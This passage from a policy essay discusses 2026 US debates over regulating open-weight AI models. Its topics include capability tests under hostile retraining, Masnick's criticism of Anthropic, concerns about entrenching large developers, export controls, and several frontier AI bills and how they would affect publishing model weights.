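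A test of this kind could give developers a reason to filter their data. Under a voluntary system, a developer who filters takes on a small burden and may fall behind a competitor who doesn't. If a model must pass a biology test under hostile retraining before release, filtering becomes a way to keep releasing open weights. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules as another possibility, and said testing should decide whether such methods are good enough.

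In the headline of his article on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He pointed out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model and had itself trained on pirated books. In his view, distillation is a form of learning from other people's results, and treating it as theft would hurt American developers. He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that came to run much of the internet. He argued that if the US restricts open models, the next generation of software will depend on foreign ones.

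These are good reasons to be suspicious of a crackdown on distillation, which would help Anthropic against cheaper rivals, but they are weaker reasons to be suspicious of safety tests. A model's ability to help someone make a virus has nothing to do with whether its developer copied another model's answers, and the danger is no smaller if the company asking for tests is a hypocrite.

A stronger objection is that the tests could entrench the largest companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported this concern from critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle but raises a similar worry about well-funded developers. A high capability threshold would protect most volunteer groups at first, but less so as small developers learned to build models that only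 a large company could afford in 2026. The regulator would also have to decide which models are capable enough to count, and large companies would have more staff to argue about it.

In June, the government had restricted Anthropic's own Fable 5. The company called the order disproportionate and said that other models had the same capability. Supporters of open weights often make the same argument about their models. It is reasonable in both cases if somebody has compared the models, and independent tests would be the most convincing comparison.

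Amodei acknowledged that testing has a large gap, because American law cannot require a laboratory in Beijing to test a model before publishing it. Even if US developers tested their models thoroughly, one untested foreign model of similar ability could give attackers what they want. He thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would also suffer from them.

### From a possible ban to bills on frontier AI

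Governments have few useful ways to restrict a model after publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest example, because a government can stop a shipment of hardware more easily than a download. A rule against hosting Chinese models in the US would make them less convenient for ordinary businesses but would hardly affect a criminal who already had a copy.

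By September Congress was considering a gentler approach, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a legal safe harbor for open weights, noting that developers around the world now tend to start with Chinese models. Both proposals treat the lack of competitive American open models as a problem in itself, a view close to the July letter's.

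It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to this change. The companies behind it had plenty of influence, but officials had already dropped each of their proposed restrictions once, and even Anthropic opposed a ban. The safety measures probably mattered less than the argument about competition with China. The exchange was still a draft in September, and the alliance's tools would not have addressed a complaint about theft.

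The stricter bills of December 2026 cover dangerous models in general. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They would affect open-weight models differently from closed ones, mainly because of when the government could act.

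| Bill | Main feature | Likely consequence for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | The government could stop publication while that was still possible |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft, unrelated to the exchange) | Evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against other people | Developers might hesitate to publish if they could be liable for modified copies |
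| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Developers would keep more discretion, though the government could still block a dangerous model |

Approval before release suits open-weight models better than a power to intervene later, because an order issued after release cannot recall the copies. But a mistaken approval would also be permanent, so regulators would have a reason to be more cautious with open models, and a long delay could amount to the ban that the July signatories feared. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

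Making companies liable for strangers' modifications could lead them to stop publishing weights, as open-model developers feared in California. But if developers had no liability for modified copies, they would have little reason to make their models harder to misuse. Congress could make liability depend on whether the developer had tested for hostile retraining and used the protections available at the time.

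The size of the developers covered matters just as much to user groups. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A revenue threshold exempts volunteers like EleutherAI's. It would also exempt a start-up that had raised billions but sold almost nothing, even if it published a more dangerous model than any larger competitor.
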